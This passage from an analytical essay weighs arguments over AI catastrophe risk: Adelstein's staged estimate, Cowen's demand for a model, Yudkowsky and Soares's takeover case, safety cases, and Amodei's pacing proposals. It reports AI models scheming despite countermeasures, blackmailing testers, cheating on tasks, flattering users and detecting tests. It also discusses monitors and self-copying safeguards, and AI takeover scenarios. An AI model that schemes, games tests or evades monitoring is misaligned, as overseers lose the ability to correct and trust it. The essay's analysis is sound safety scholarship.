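An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the checking. Suppose AI researchers propose 100 alignment methods, of which 10 would work. Human checkers approve 90 percent of the methods that work and 20 percent of those that don't. They will approve 9 good methods and 18 bad ones, so an approved method has a one-in-three chance of working. If better tests cut the approval rate for bad methods from 20 percent to 2 percent, that chance rises to 83 percent, even though the AI researchers are no more capable. Inflated write-ups like those in Epoch's test would lower that chance.

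Companies could adapt the test with planted deceptions to measure some of this before they depend on it. They would ask AI researchers to remove planted faults, then count both missed faults and false reports of success. Success would not prove that the researchers could handle faults nobody had thought of, but it would give people a reason for confidence that the promise of smarter researchers alone could not.

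### Adelstein's 2.6 percent

Matthew Adelstein's estimate in his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book shows how much a hope for better methods can matter. He lists five things that could prevent misaligned AI from killing or disempowering everyone, and gives each a probability that assumes everything above it in the table has failed.

| What could prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance that it doesn't |
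|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superhuman agents | 10% | 0.9 |
| Training much like today's aligns them | 70% | 0.3 |
| More sophisticated methods align them | 70% | 0.3 |
| A near miss leads people to shut them down | 60% | 0.4 |
| The systems are unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 0.8 |

Catastrophe requires all five to fail, so its probability is

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026, or 2.6 percent.

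A strict critic might give no credit for methods that nobody has yet shown to work on a superhuman system. Removing the third line raises the estimate to 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 8.6 percent, which is more than triple the original but still far below the pessimists' 90 percent. Most of the gap comes from Adelstein's other assumptions, which may be wrong for reasons unrelated to naming a technique.

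In a 2026 reply, Harms accused Adelstein of the multiple-stage fallacy, a term Yudkowsky coined about ten years earlier. The fallacy is to break an event into stages, give each a moderate probability, and multiply until the event looks very unlikely. Yudkowsky argued that people who do this don't revise the later probabilities enough after imagining that the earlier stages have gone a certain way, overlook other routes to the same event, and avoid extreme probabilities.

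Adelstein knew about the fallacy but denied committing it, because at each stage he had explicitly assumed that the earlier safeguards had failed. He contrasted his estimate with a well-known argument by the forecaster Nate Silver about the stages Donald Trump would have to pass. Adelstein noted that anyone who had passed the first three would very likely pass the rest. Harms replied that people can say they are assuming an earlier failure without grasping what it would mean.

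Harms's best evidence is the list of reasons Adelstein gives for expecting more sophisticated methods to work. One is that developers can shape a system's drives through reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour. But Adelstein considers these methods only for the case where reinforcement learning has already failed. He also cites training in many different environments at both stages. He therefore counts some of the same evidence twice, once as a reason alignment will succeed by default and again as a reason it will succeed after the default has failed. Harms initially thought that the default stage covered only training on human ratings. He later accepted that Adelstein had probably meant current methods in general, which would make the overlap larger.

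The stages are also likely to be correlated. Suppose there is a 75 percent chance that alignment is easy. If it is easy, any serious approach has a 90 percent chance of working, and if it is hard, each has a 10 percent chance. Default training then works with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 percent, which is Adelstein's figure. The more sophisticated methods, on their own, have the same chance. But if default training fails, alignment is probably hard. The chance that it is easy falls from 75 percent to 25, so the chance that the other methods work falls from 70 percent to 30. Putting 30 percent in the third line raises the overall result from 2.6 to 6.0 percent.

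Adelstein can reject those numbers. The default might fail for a reason that a better method would easily fix, as randomising the coin's position did in CoinRun. But he would have to explain why failure at the default stage is such weak evidence of how hard the problem is.

Harms proposes merging the two alignment stages, which gives a 91 percent chance that alignment works by one means or the other. This doesn't change the final result, but 91 percent looks much bolder than two separate estimates of 70 percent. If Adelstein had asked a single question about alignment and answered 70 percent, his result would have been 8.6 percent instead of 2.6 percent.

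The same trick can make catastrophe look likely. Harms imagines someone who gives humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving superhuman AI in each of the next hundred years, because 99 percent feels cautious for a distant year such as 2093. That person ends up with a 63 percent chance of extinction without knowing anything in particular about 2093. Harms then does something similar. He says that a near miss helps only if the AI is frightening, people notice, they unite against it, they win, and they then ban the technology more or less permanently. At 80 percent each, these five steps together have a 33 percent chance, compared with Adelstein's 60 percent. The steps are real, but they are also correlated, because people who have noticed a frightening AI and united against it are more likely to ban it afterwards.

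| Change to Adelstein's estimate | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6% |
| A near miss leads to a lasting shutdown only 33% of the time | 4.4% |
| Later methods have a 30% chance after default training fails | 6.0% |
| No credit for later methods | 8.6% |
| No credit for default training or later methods | 29% |
| No credit for either, and a 33% chance of a lasting shutdown | 48% |

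Even the last line is far from near-certainty, but part of the gap comes from possibilities that pessimists accept. Harms points out that a worldwide ban would be consistent with Yudkowsky and Soares's conditional claim. Without the chance that nobody builds them and the chance of a shutdown, Adelstein's figures give 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 7.2 percent. On that comparison, he disagrees with the pessimists almost entirely about whether alignment will work. The 2.6 percent does not cover all the dangers. He also estimates about an 8 percent chance that people use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways.

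Harms also said he had expected the section on solving alignment to argue that many clever researchers are trying to invent solutions, that nobody can know in advance what an invention will be, and that Adelstein optimistically gives them a 70 percent chance. Instead, he found mostly techniques that Adelstein had already counted, along with the hope that AI would do the research. Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, does not share Adelstein's optimism, but he saw an appeal to methods not yet invented as the natural argument for this stage. That argument would have avoided the double counting, but to justify 70 percent, Adelstein would still have needed evidence about the search, such as how many independent approaches researchers are trying and how they would recognise one that worked.

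## Whether predictions of catastrophe meet the same standard

Pessimists ask hopeful people to explain how things go right. Critics answer that pessimists don't explain how things go wrong either, or say what people should expect to see beforehand. If the critics are right, a rule that excludes vague hopes from the calculation should also exclude the prediction of catastrophe.

### Cowen's request for a model

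In the March 2023 essay *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can predict the longer-term effects of a radical new technology, just as nobody at the start of printing had any real idea what it would change. He also suggested that thinking about AI makes people gloomy because destroying is easier than creating, so it is easier to tell a story in which everything blows up than to describe how a complicated society holds together.

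If Cowen is right about that, hopeful accounts would be less detailed than gloomy ones even if things were going to turn out well, so comparing how much detail the two sides offer would reveal little. But this would not show that the good outcome is likely. Cowen went further, calling extinction a distant possibility, like every other imaginable future, and concluding that society should go ahead with AI.

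The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth, a case where nobody would be reassured by not knowing what to expect.

Alexander considers three ways to rescue Cowen's argument. The first is that disasters that kill everyone are so rare that people should assume a low risk, but the rate depends on the comparison. None of about a hundred major inventions since the start of farming has wiped out humanity, whereas, by his rough count, about a dozen human-like species have produced a more intelligent successor, which wiped them out each time. The second is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, but then anyone could halve the risk by thinking up another hundred.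 The third is that people should treat the risk from an unproven danger as zero. Doctors did that early in the COVID pandemic when they said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, although there was also no evidence that it didn't.

Alexander puts the chance of extinction from AI at 33 percent, which makes him a moderate. He adds that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it 50 percent, and any other figure needs a specific argument. Such ignorance is rare. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, Yudkowsky recalls an Australian who put his odds of winning a new lottery at fifty-fifty, because "either I win or I don't". Alexander's reply to Cowen succeeds, but it also applies to anyone who gets a 99 percent chance of extinction from ignorance alone.

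Cowen later made a more precise request, for an "actual mathematical model" of how the world would end. Cowen (2023), in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, links to an interview in which he said he had asked well-informed people for one. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* quotes his comparison with epidemics and climate change, for which scientists publish models that others can inspect and test against data. He said that AI risk had been seriously discussed for about twenty years and that he could not find such a model for it.

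Several people have since supplied models. *A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk* starts from a textbook market in which everyone owns some goods and trades at prices that balance supply and demand. One trader is a superhuman AI, which can kill the others before trading begins and take what they own. If *k* is 1 when it does so and 0 when it doesn't, then

value the AI can spend = (1 − *k*) × (value of its own goods) + *k* × (value of everyone's goods).

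Killing everyone never reduces this sum, so the model always has an equilibrium in which the AI does so, and no other equilibrium leaves the AI better off. The post admits that adding such an option feels almost like cheating. The model assumes that the AI can kill everyone and that none of its aims would hold it back, which are the two points in dispute. The model also leaves out production, and one commenter suggested that people might be worth more to the AI alive because they make things. The post ends by asking sceptics to publish their own models.

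*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turns Carlsmith's 2022 argument into a larger probability calculation. In a third, very simple model, alignment rises at first and then collapses once AI systems become better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing them. Its maker sent it to Cowen, who agreed that it was not actual evidence.

These efforts supply mathematics, but no data to test it against. Such data may be too much to ask for. A reply to *Tyler Cowen's challenge* describes a hypothetical observer ten million years ago trying to model the threat that the descendants of chimpanzees would pose to the descendants of ground sloths. The two animals lived on different continents, a sloth could crush a chimpanzee, and there was no trend to extrapolate. The lack of a model would not have made the sloths any safer, but the observer would also have had no good grounds for being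 99 percent confident that they would go extinct.

### What the theory rules out

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a narrower demand than Cowen's in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded the AI company Mechanize, and the essay answers critics who say their work will destroy the world. They ask Yudkowsky and Soares what their theory predicts about earlier, weaker systems, without requiring them to produce an unfriendly superhuman system as evidence. If the theory predicts nothing about weaker systems, they argue, nobody could ever show it to be false.

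Barnett and colleagues write that millions of people use AI every day in situations its training never covered, and hardly anyone has caught a system plotting to kill everybody. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence, because companies trained it to seem friendly and many different aims could produce the same behaviour. Barnett and colleagues object that this reasoning would justify suspecting anyone. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, they argue, but nobody should think so without a specific sign of it.

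S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, answers that no existing model could survive without people or take over the world, so it would gain nothing by trying. If both sides expect weak systems not to try, the absence of plots isn't evidence for either view. The cookie example also leaves out that we trust the colleague because we have long experience of how people behave when they have the chance to do harm. Nobody has that experience with superhuman systems.

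The two sides disagree about what the known failures show. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training produces "alien drives" and list six kinds of case as evidence, including models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on programming tasks or flattered users into delusion. Barnett and colleagues say that blackmail, cheating and flattery are distinctly human, and that the list therefore supports the opposite theory. S.K. offers a stranger example, a version of ChatGPT that became obsessed with spirals and got users to post about them. S.K. also points out that human drives would be little comfort, since humans have committed genocide.

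Both sides can cite the same six cases as evidence for their theories because neither said in advance which behaviour would count as alien. This is a fair criticism of the pessimists, who have had longer to specify this and claim more confidence. But pessimists expected powerful, general AI when many people thought it was impossible. They deserve more credit for that than those people do, but not more than a moderate who expected it too.

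### Knowing the end without knowing the path

The pessimists' main defence is that people can sometimes predict an endpoint when they can't predict the path. A third of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells the story of an invented AI called Sable that takes over the world. The book's *Resources for Part II* states that the story is not a prediction. Each turn may be plausible, but by the conjunction rule, the particular path becomes very unlikely after a few turns. The outcome can still be predictable if many paths lead to it.

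This answers only some objections to the story. Kraus finds it implausible that Sable's makers do no real safety testing and that nobody suspects an AI when a terrible plague breaks out. The book doesn't predict those details, so their implausibility alone doesn't weaken its prediction of catastrophe. But the prediction would be weaker if most other paths to catastrophe also required people to be that careless.

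*Belief in Intelligence*, an older essay by Yudkowsky, explains the defence with chess. Yudkowsky asks what he is predicting when he calls Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, a highly intelligent player. He plays too badly to foresee Kasparov's moves, and would guess the same moves for Kasparov as for an ordinary grandmaster. But he does expect Kasparov to win. Chess ratings even put a number on such expectations. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should score, on average, a fraction

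1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

of the available points. That is 91 percent for a lead of 400 points and 99 percent for a lead of 800, and the formula contains no information about moves.

The second example is an ice cube in a glass of hot water. Quirk quotes it from the book, along with the lottery example, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* Nobody can calculate where each molecule will be in ten minutes, but the ice will melt, because heat flows from the water into the ice along almost every path the molecules could take.

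A comment by Vaniver on *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* adds an example from arithmetic. The number 139 factorial, the product of every whole number from 1 to 139, has 239 digits. Someone who has not worked it out might give each possible last digit a 10 percent chance. But 10 is one of the numbers multiplied, so the last digit must be 0. Finding a digit in the middle takes a long calculation.

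Vaniver thinks Yudkowsky has found reasoning about AI that is less tidy than this but equally hard to unsee. To someone who has seen it, "it could go either way" sounds wrong, because gravity pulls down and nothing comparable pushes up. Clymer replied that he knows of no argument for doom that is that simple or precise. He accepts that someone may reasonably have the intuition that AI will scheme and that people are probably doomed, but he finds the question too messy for high confidence.

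In the chess and ice examples, the forecaster knows of a process that pushes most paths to the same end, and has a record of it doing so. Other predictions can be tested against these two conditions. The factorial example doesn't need a record because the result can be proved.

| Prediction | What pushes most paths to one end | Record |
|---|---|---|
| The much stronger chess player wins | Better choices, move after move | Millions of rated games |
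| Ice melts in hot water | Heat flows into the ice | Every glass anyone has watched |
| 139 factorial ends in 0 | One of the factors is 10 | None needed, since there is a proof |
| Superhuman AI leads to catastrophe | Training leaves unintended aims, and the stronger side gets its way | Some for each half in other settings, none for superhuman systems |
| People make superhuman AI safe | Motivated people find and correct errors | Good for many technologies, none for superhuman systems |

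The record matters because another process can still override a real one. If someone puts the glass of water in a freezer, the ice cube melts and then the whole glass freezes. To predict the outcome, the forecaster has to know both that heat flows into ice and that nobody will use the freezer.

### Whether the AI case passes

The pessimists predict that a superhuman system will end up with aims that conflict with human control or survival, and that it will then get its way. The chess example supports only the second part. Kraus quotes the book's comparison of such a conflict to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army, which is also about strength.

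Even that part is less certain than a stronger player's win at chess. Chess players start with equal pieces, but people would start with control of the power stations, the factories and the police. Extra pieces can make up for less skill, which is why strong players have long started without a rook or a queen to give weaker ones a fair game. Kraus also expects that billions of other capable AI agents may exist by then, and that cheap models could monitor for signs of malice. Still, it is reasonable to bet on a vastly more capable opponent, and a pessimist could fairly give this part a very high probability.

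The first part has a weaker basis. In Clymer's summary of the book's argument, a system given new powers could end up pursuing any of a huge number of aims, the vast majority of which are incompatible with human survival. This argument counts possibilities, as Cowen's seemed to, so Alexander's objection to counting applies here too. Training is meant to make some aims much more likely than others, unlike a lottery draw, in which every ticket is equally likely. The number of bad aims is therefore little evidence of how likely a system is to end up with one.

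Besides the counting argument, the pessimists compare training to evolution, as in the birth control example. Barnett and colleagues think the comparison is misleading. Evolution can change only genes, which hold little information compared with a brain and nothing of what an animal learns in its lifetime. Training adjusts every number in the network directly, so they find it more like bringing up a child. Someone raised where everybody condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. S.K. replies that plenty of people raised to condemn sex outside marriage have it anyway.

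Both examples are accurate, and together they suggest that training shapes aims strongly but not completely. The CoinRun example shows that unintended aims can arise, but not that nearly every path leads to aims people couldn't survive, which a near-certain prediction of catastrophe requires. Suppose a system with hostile aims would have a 99 percent chance of winning. If the chance of such aims is 60 percent, the chance of catastrophe is 0.6 × 0.99, or about 59 percent. For the chance of catastrophe to reach 95 percent, the chance of hostile aims would have to be about 96 percent.

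The prediction also depends on whether people mean losing control to AI or human extinction. Another commenter on Clymer's post was 95 percent convinced that superhuman AI built soon would take over, but gave only a 10 to 30 percent chance that everyone would die if it did. That makes extinction roughly 10 to 29 percent likely. Many more paths lead to loss of control than to extinction, and evidence for the first does not automatically support the second.

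*Book Review*, a long and mostly approving summary of the book, quotes its principle that "pathways are harder to predict than endpoints", but the reviewer adds "probably" to the claim that everyone dies. That qualification seems right to anyone who accepts the pessimists' process but finds its record too thin to justify certainty.

### The same defence for moderates

If a process and a record can stand in for a path, moderates may use them too. In their process, many people with strong reasons to avoid disaster keep finding and correcting errors. The corrections push towards a safe system, whichever faults appear first. A moderate who says this doesn't have to name the fixes, just as Yudkowsky doesn't have to name Kasparov's moves.

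One commenter on Clymer's post applied this idea to the ice. The commenter wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares treat each new generation of AI as drifting further from alignment, as if improvement would break a law of physics. But an agent that wants an ice cube to stay frozen can work to keep it frozen, much as living things maintain themselves against decay. A human-level system could likewise try to build successors slightly better aligned than itself.

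Barnett and colleagues cite the record of cars, planes and electricity, which all became much safer through trial and error. They expect trial and error to work for AI too, because AI will pass through many intermediate levels of power. Microsoft, for example, has an intermediate level of power, since nobody can easily switch it off but it cannot take over the world. AI systems at that level could resist control in some circumstances and not others, and people could learn from how those systems behaved.

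Yudkowsky and Soares answer with an analogy. If people tried to enslave young dragons, it would not matter whether the dragons grew up quickly or slowly, because once grown they would turn on their owners together. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether a slow childhood would help to tame them. Kraus adds that the book gives no clear reason to expect a clean break between systems weak enough to study and systems too strong to stop. But the moderates' record also has a gap, because it comes from technologies that largely met the conditions for repair. Vaniver's counterexample is computer security, a field where repair never finishes.

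Suppose each generation of AI adds 10 serious faults, and people remove 80 percent of all the faults present before the next generation. Two faults remain after the first round and 2.4 after the second, and the number levels off at 2.5. If people remove 95 percent, it levels off at about 0.5. But if each generation adds 50 percent more faults than the one before, the number left over eventually grows by 50 percent per generation too, unless people also get better at finding them. People correct errors in all three cases, but whether this leads to safety depends on these rates and on whether one remaining fault is enough to kill everyone.

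### What each side expects to see first

A prediction about an endpoint usually implies something about what happens before it. A scientist who expects a much warmer climate in 2100 can't forecast next month's weather, but does expect 2070 to be warmer than today. Radioactive decay is an exception. If an atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say when it will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is 1 in 2⁶⁰, less than one in a billion billion. Physicists can be that confident about one atom because they have observed vast numbers of others. Nobody has observed other civilisations building superhuman AI, so evidence about how it ends has to come from what happens along the way.

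One observation pessimists cite is that scheming (covertly working against the developers) can continue after developers train against it. Vaniver pointed to a 2025 study in which models schemed and the countermeasures did not quite stop them. Vaniver put the chance of such a result at 25 percent on a view like Carlsmith's and more than 75 percent on a view like MIRI's, so the result favours MIRI's view by about 3 to 1. Someone who had put 20 percent on MIRI's view and the rest on Carlsmith's would raise MIRI's to 43 percent.

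Clymer doubted that the models were scheming, since most of the behaviour was rare and some of the instructions were ambiguous. One of the study's researchers replied that they had ruled out confusion in some of the tests, though he agreed that current models don't scheme consistently. He expects new techniques to keep reducing such behaviour without eliminating it, and says that even a rate of zero would not show that the problem was solved. That may be true, but it limits how the result can be used as evidence. If persistent scheming counts 3 to 1 for the pessimists because they gave it 75 percent and their rivals gave it 25, its disappearance has to count 3 to 1 against them. Vaniver conceded that MIRI's side probably didn't register any predictions in advance about when scheming would appear, so the 75 percent was reconstructed afterwards.

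Barnett and colleagues point to an opposing trend, in which OpenAI's models became much more controllable and more willing to follow instructions from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because the company released them, saw problems and patched them. If correction is the stronger process, this trend should continue as models become more capable. UK AISI's 2026 simulations gave mixed results, with Anthropic's newer models improving and OpenAI's getting worse.

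The two sides also disagree about how AI systems will treat one another. Yudkowsky and Soares expect advanced systems to be able to coordinate with each other and exclude people. Clymer says that, in his experience, models that occasionally scheme usually report each other, so a developer can detect most dangerous behavior by having one model monitor another. Developers could test this in each new generation by giving one model a chance to report another's misconduct and counting how often it does. S.K. would say that a model has no reason to join a plot it knows will fail, so these tests are informative only if the models believe the plot could succeed.

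## Expecting a good outcome and relying on one

Even a forecast that passed every test the two sides could agree on would give only the probability of a good outcome, which is not enough for a company to decide whether to build a superhuman system. People may need much more than that probability before they act as if the good outcome will happen. The dispute over mechanisms often confuses expecting a good outcome with relying on one.

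Suppose an engineer thinks a half-built bridge has an 80 percent chance of being ready by June, because the contractor has always solved whatever problems came up. The forecast is sensible even though nobody can list this year's problems or their solutions, and it is a good enough reason to draft a new bus timetable. But nobody should drive a bus onto the bridge in June without first checking that it is finished.

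Any forecast about AI should likewise include the chance that someone will find an alignment method nobody can name today. But a company that switches on a superhuman system before anyone has found such a method is relying on something that doesn't exist. Yudkowsky's complaint that there is no plan is therefore a much better argument against building such a system now than for believing that people will never have a plan.

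### How sure is sure enough

A moderate who has studied the search for alignment methods might reasonably put 80 percent on a good outcome without being able to name a method. But relying on that outcome would mean accepting a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. British safety regulators generally treat a 1-in-10,000 chance of death per year as the most that a dangerous site may impose on a member of the public. Spread evenly over twenty years, a 20 percent chance of catastrophe is about 1.1 percent a year, more than 100 times that limit, and the limit was meant for accidents that leave most people alive.

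How high the probability must be depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the probability of a good outcome if a company goes ahead, *G* the gain from that outcome compared with holding back, and *L* the loss from a catastrophe. Going ahead is better on average only if

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, which is the same as *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

If the probability of a good outcome, *p*, is 80 percent, proceeding makes sense only if the loss from a bad outcome is less than four times the gain from a good one. If the loss is 99 times the gain, *p* must exceed 99 percent. Two people with the same forecast can therefore disagree about whether to proceed if they value the outcomes differently.

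They may also disagree about what happens if the company holds back. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) argues that regulating AI too much would do far less harm than regulating it too little, and that a society which stopped developing AI would very probably start again. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, the blogger wolajacy (2026) argues that never building superhuman AI would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Wolajacy thinks a pause could easily last, because current progress depends on a surge of investment that would be hard to restart once investors lost confidence.

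Suppose wolajacy is right that never building it would be as bad as a catastrophe, and that a ten-year wait would raise the chance of a good outcome from 80 to 95 percent. Waiting is still the better choice if the chance of restarting is above about 84 percent (0.80 / 0.95). By wolajacy's own account, steadily improving computer chips would keep pushing AI forward in the long run, which suggests a long delay more than a permanent end.

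### The safety case

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use and setting. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began to require one from offshore platform operators. The regulator must accept the safety case before a platform can operate.

The burden of proving that a system is safe falls on the operator, who knows most about it, chooses to create the danger and collects the profit, while other people bear much of the harm. This makes ignorance about the system a reason not to go ahead until someone reduces it. If critics had to prove danger instead, ignorance would count in favour of going ahead, which is the mistake Scott Alexander found in Tyler Cowen's argument.

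For example, an AI company might want a model to write software on its internal network for six months. In its safety case, the company would claim that the model cannot cause a catastrophe in that time. It would support this with narrower claims, such as that the model has no access to the files it would need to copy itself, that a monitor catches any attempt to get them, and that staff can shut the model down within minutes. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as the share of 1,000 staged attempts that the monitor caught. The company would need a new safety case before selling the same model to the public.

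Even a model that sometimes fails can get a perfect test score. One that fails 3 percent of the time would pass 100 independent trials in a row about one time in twenty, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, the company would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble real use, which is hard to arrange because models often detect signs that they are being tested.

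A safety case doesn't always have to describe a mechanism. For a medicine, good trial results can be enough. But a failed drug trial harms a limited number of patients, whereas people might not survive a failed trial of a superhuman system with real power. If a company can't run that trial safely, it needs a well-supported account of why the system would be safe, so it is reasonable for pessimists to demand that a safety case name a technique. A search process can explain why a company expects to have a safety case in three years, but it can't replace one today.

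Probably no company could meet this standard soon. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. With no agreed standard and strong pressure to continue, auditors might approve dangerous work anyway. Westover compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. Blocking a model's deployment also would not stop thieves from stealing the ideas behind it.

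If auditors applied the standard honestly, the lack of a convincing argument would stop the project, as it should. Westover worries that they wouldn't, and the remedy is to have other restraints as well, such as limits on the computing power that companies may use for AI research.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes three abilities that people need: to make new AI capabilities safe, to judge how risky a given step would be, and to hold back when safety requires it. Hope for an unforeseen fix concerns only the first. Researchers could be lucky enough to find one and still be too late, because a company had misjudged the danger or could not stop while they finished.

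### Preparing for luck without counting on it

Yudkowsky leaves room for luck too. His term "positive model violation" means the world turns out easier than a person's best account of it allowed. One commenter explained the idea with a lottery. Someone who buys a ticket and wins is surprised but still understands lotteries correctly, while someone who wins without buying a ticket learns that they misunderstood how the lottery works.

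Yudkowsky accepts that such violations happen, though he expects more bad surprises than good ones. He advises people to keep working on the problem as it appears to be, so that they have the resources and judgement to use a good surprise if one comes. He thinks it is a mistake to choose one particular surprise and plan as though it will happen, on the grounds that everyone is dead otherwise. He warns that people who do this once tend to do it again whenever they meet another unwelcome fact. Someone who makes three independent convenient assumptions, each with a 20 percent chance of being true, is planning for a world with a probability of 0.8 percent.

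He doesn't think poor odds are a reason to give up, either. When he proposed "death with dignity", he defined dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. On that scale, improving the odds from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 counts as much as improving them from even odds to two to one in favor.

Jeffrey Ladish agreed with this strategy but found the slogan depressing. His 2022 reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, borrows a term from the card game Magic: The Gathering. An "out" is a way for a losing player to still win, such as drawing one particular card. A good player who is far behind stops trying to limit the damage, works out what could turn the game around, and plays to be ready for it.

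Ladish warns against betting everything on one clever scheme. Real life has no list of cards to check for outs, so playing to one's outs may mean spending most of the time looking for them, such as by searching for alignment methods, recruiting exceptional researchers or finding policies that buy time. Ladish admitted in the comments to knowing of no outs and described working on things that an out might require.

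Several readers thought the comparison was dangerous because a Magic player can often identify every out, or remaining way to win, but nobody can do that for AI. People who think their list is complete may ruin routes they never noticed. One reader added that it is much easier to devise a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem. Another expected a hundred people playing to their own outs to get in each other's way.

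These objections are good reasons to favour preparations that help with many routes at once. Suppose there are ten independent routes to a good outcome, each with a 1 percent chance of working if researchers have to rush and a 3 percent chance if they have two more years. The extra time raises the chance that at least one works from just under 10 percent to 26 percent. So gaining time, training researchers and making sure companies are able to stop can be justified even if nobody can say what the fix will be.

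### Moderates who want more caution

Leading moderates do not treat a hopeful forecast as permission to proceed. Karnofsky thinks luck could be enough, but says his argument is no reason to relax. Adelstein multiplies the probabilities of five stages and puts the danger at only 2.6 percent, yet he urges far more action against it. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion or so people alive, a 2.6 percent chance of it would mean about 210 million expected deaths. A person can therefore think that Yudkowsky overstates the danger almost fortyfold and still agree that companies are taking far too much risk.

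Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also combines hope with a call for restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, and that the right choices can make it "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. That is a fair objection to the forecast, but Amodei's proposed measures would be worth considering whether the risk was 2 percent or 60 percent.

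### What Amodei proposed

Amodei's essay, published on November 30, 2026, outlines a law for frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. Companies would have to disclose serious incidents and assess the risks each time they began to train such a model or use it internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

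There would also be a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much more capable model could help improve later ones. Amodei wants to prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human involvement or understanding, which is close to what Clymer's hopeful story requires. After the July incident, UK AISI took 87 days to publish its first findings about the alignment failures. A 90-day wait would barely have covered that investigation, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic is adopting as an experiment would have covered about a sixth of it.

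A waiting period puts less of the burden on the developer than a safety case does. When the wait ends, the company may go ahead unless an agency has extended the wait or blocked the model, whereas a company without an acceptable safety case cannot. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published the same day, is closer to a safety case. It includes the principle that passing each new threshold of capability "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The principle will indeed restrain nobody until someone defines "sufficient" and decides who judges it.

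David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Regulatory capture is regulation that ends up serving the established companies it was supposed to restrain. Sacks argued that a large laboratory with a single family of models can afford the fixed costs the rules impose, but that these costs would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

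The arithmetic supports this concern. If an assessment cost $2 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue could easily pay for it, but a start-up with $3 million in the bank might have to close. The burden on start-ups therefore depends largely on which models the law covers. Amodei's rules are for frontier models, and a high enough threshold would exempt the custom models that Sacks has in mind. But VandeHei and Allen say that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and alter, so a broad exemption has risks too. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to let somebody else set the threshold, but the rules could still reduce the danger.

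Others think Amodei asks for too little. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, compared independent monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision. Karpf (2026) replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank regulators have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties, and that nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself. The November essay partly meets this objection by asking for a legal power to block models. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they comply with the new law.

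Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports most of the proposals but doubts they would provide enough time. In the AI Futures Project's model, a 60-to-90-day wait on every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement.

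Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He believes people can build AI safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. He would aim to keep anyone from building a system that could end humanity until people know with high confidence how to make it safe. A developer who is unsure whether safe AI is possible could continue under Amodei's condition but would have to wait under Lifland's.
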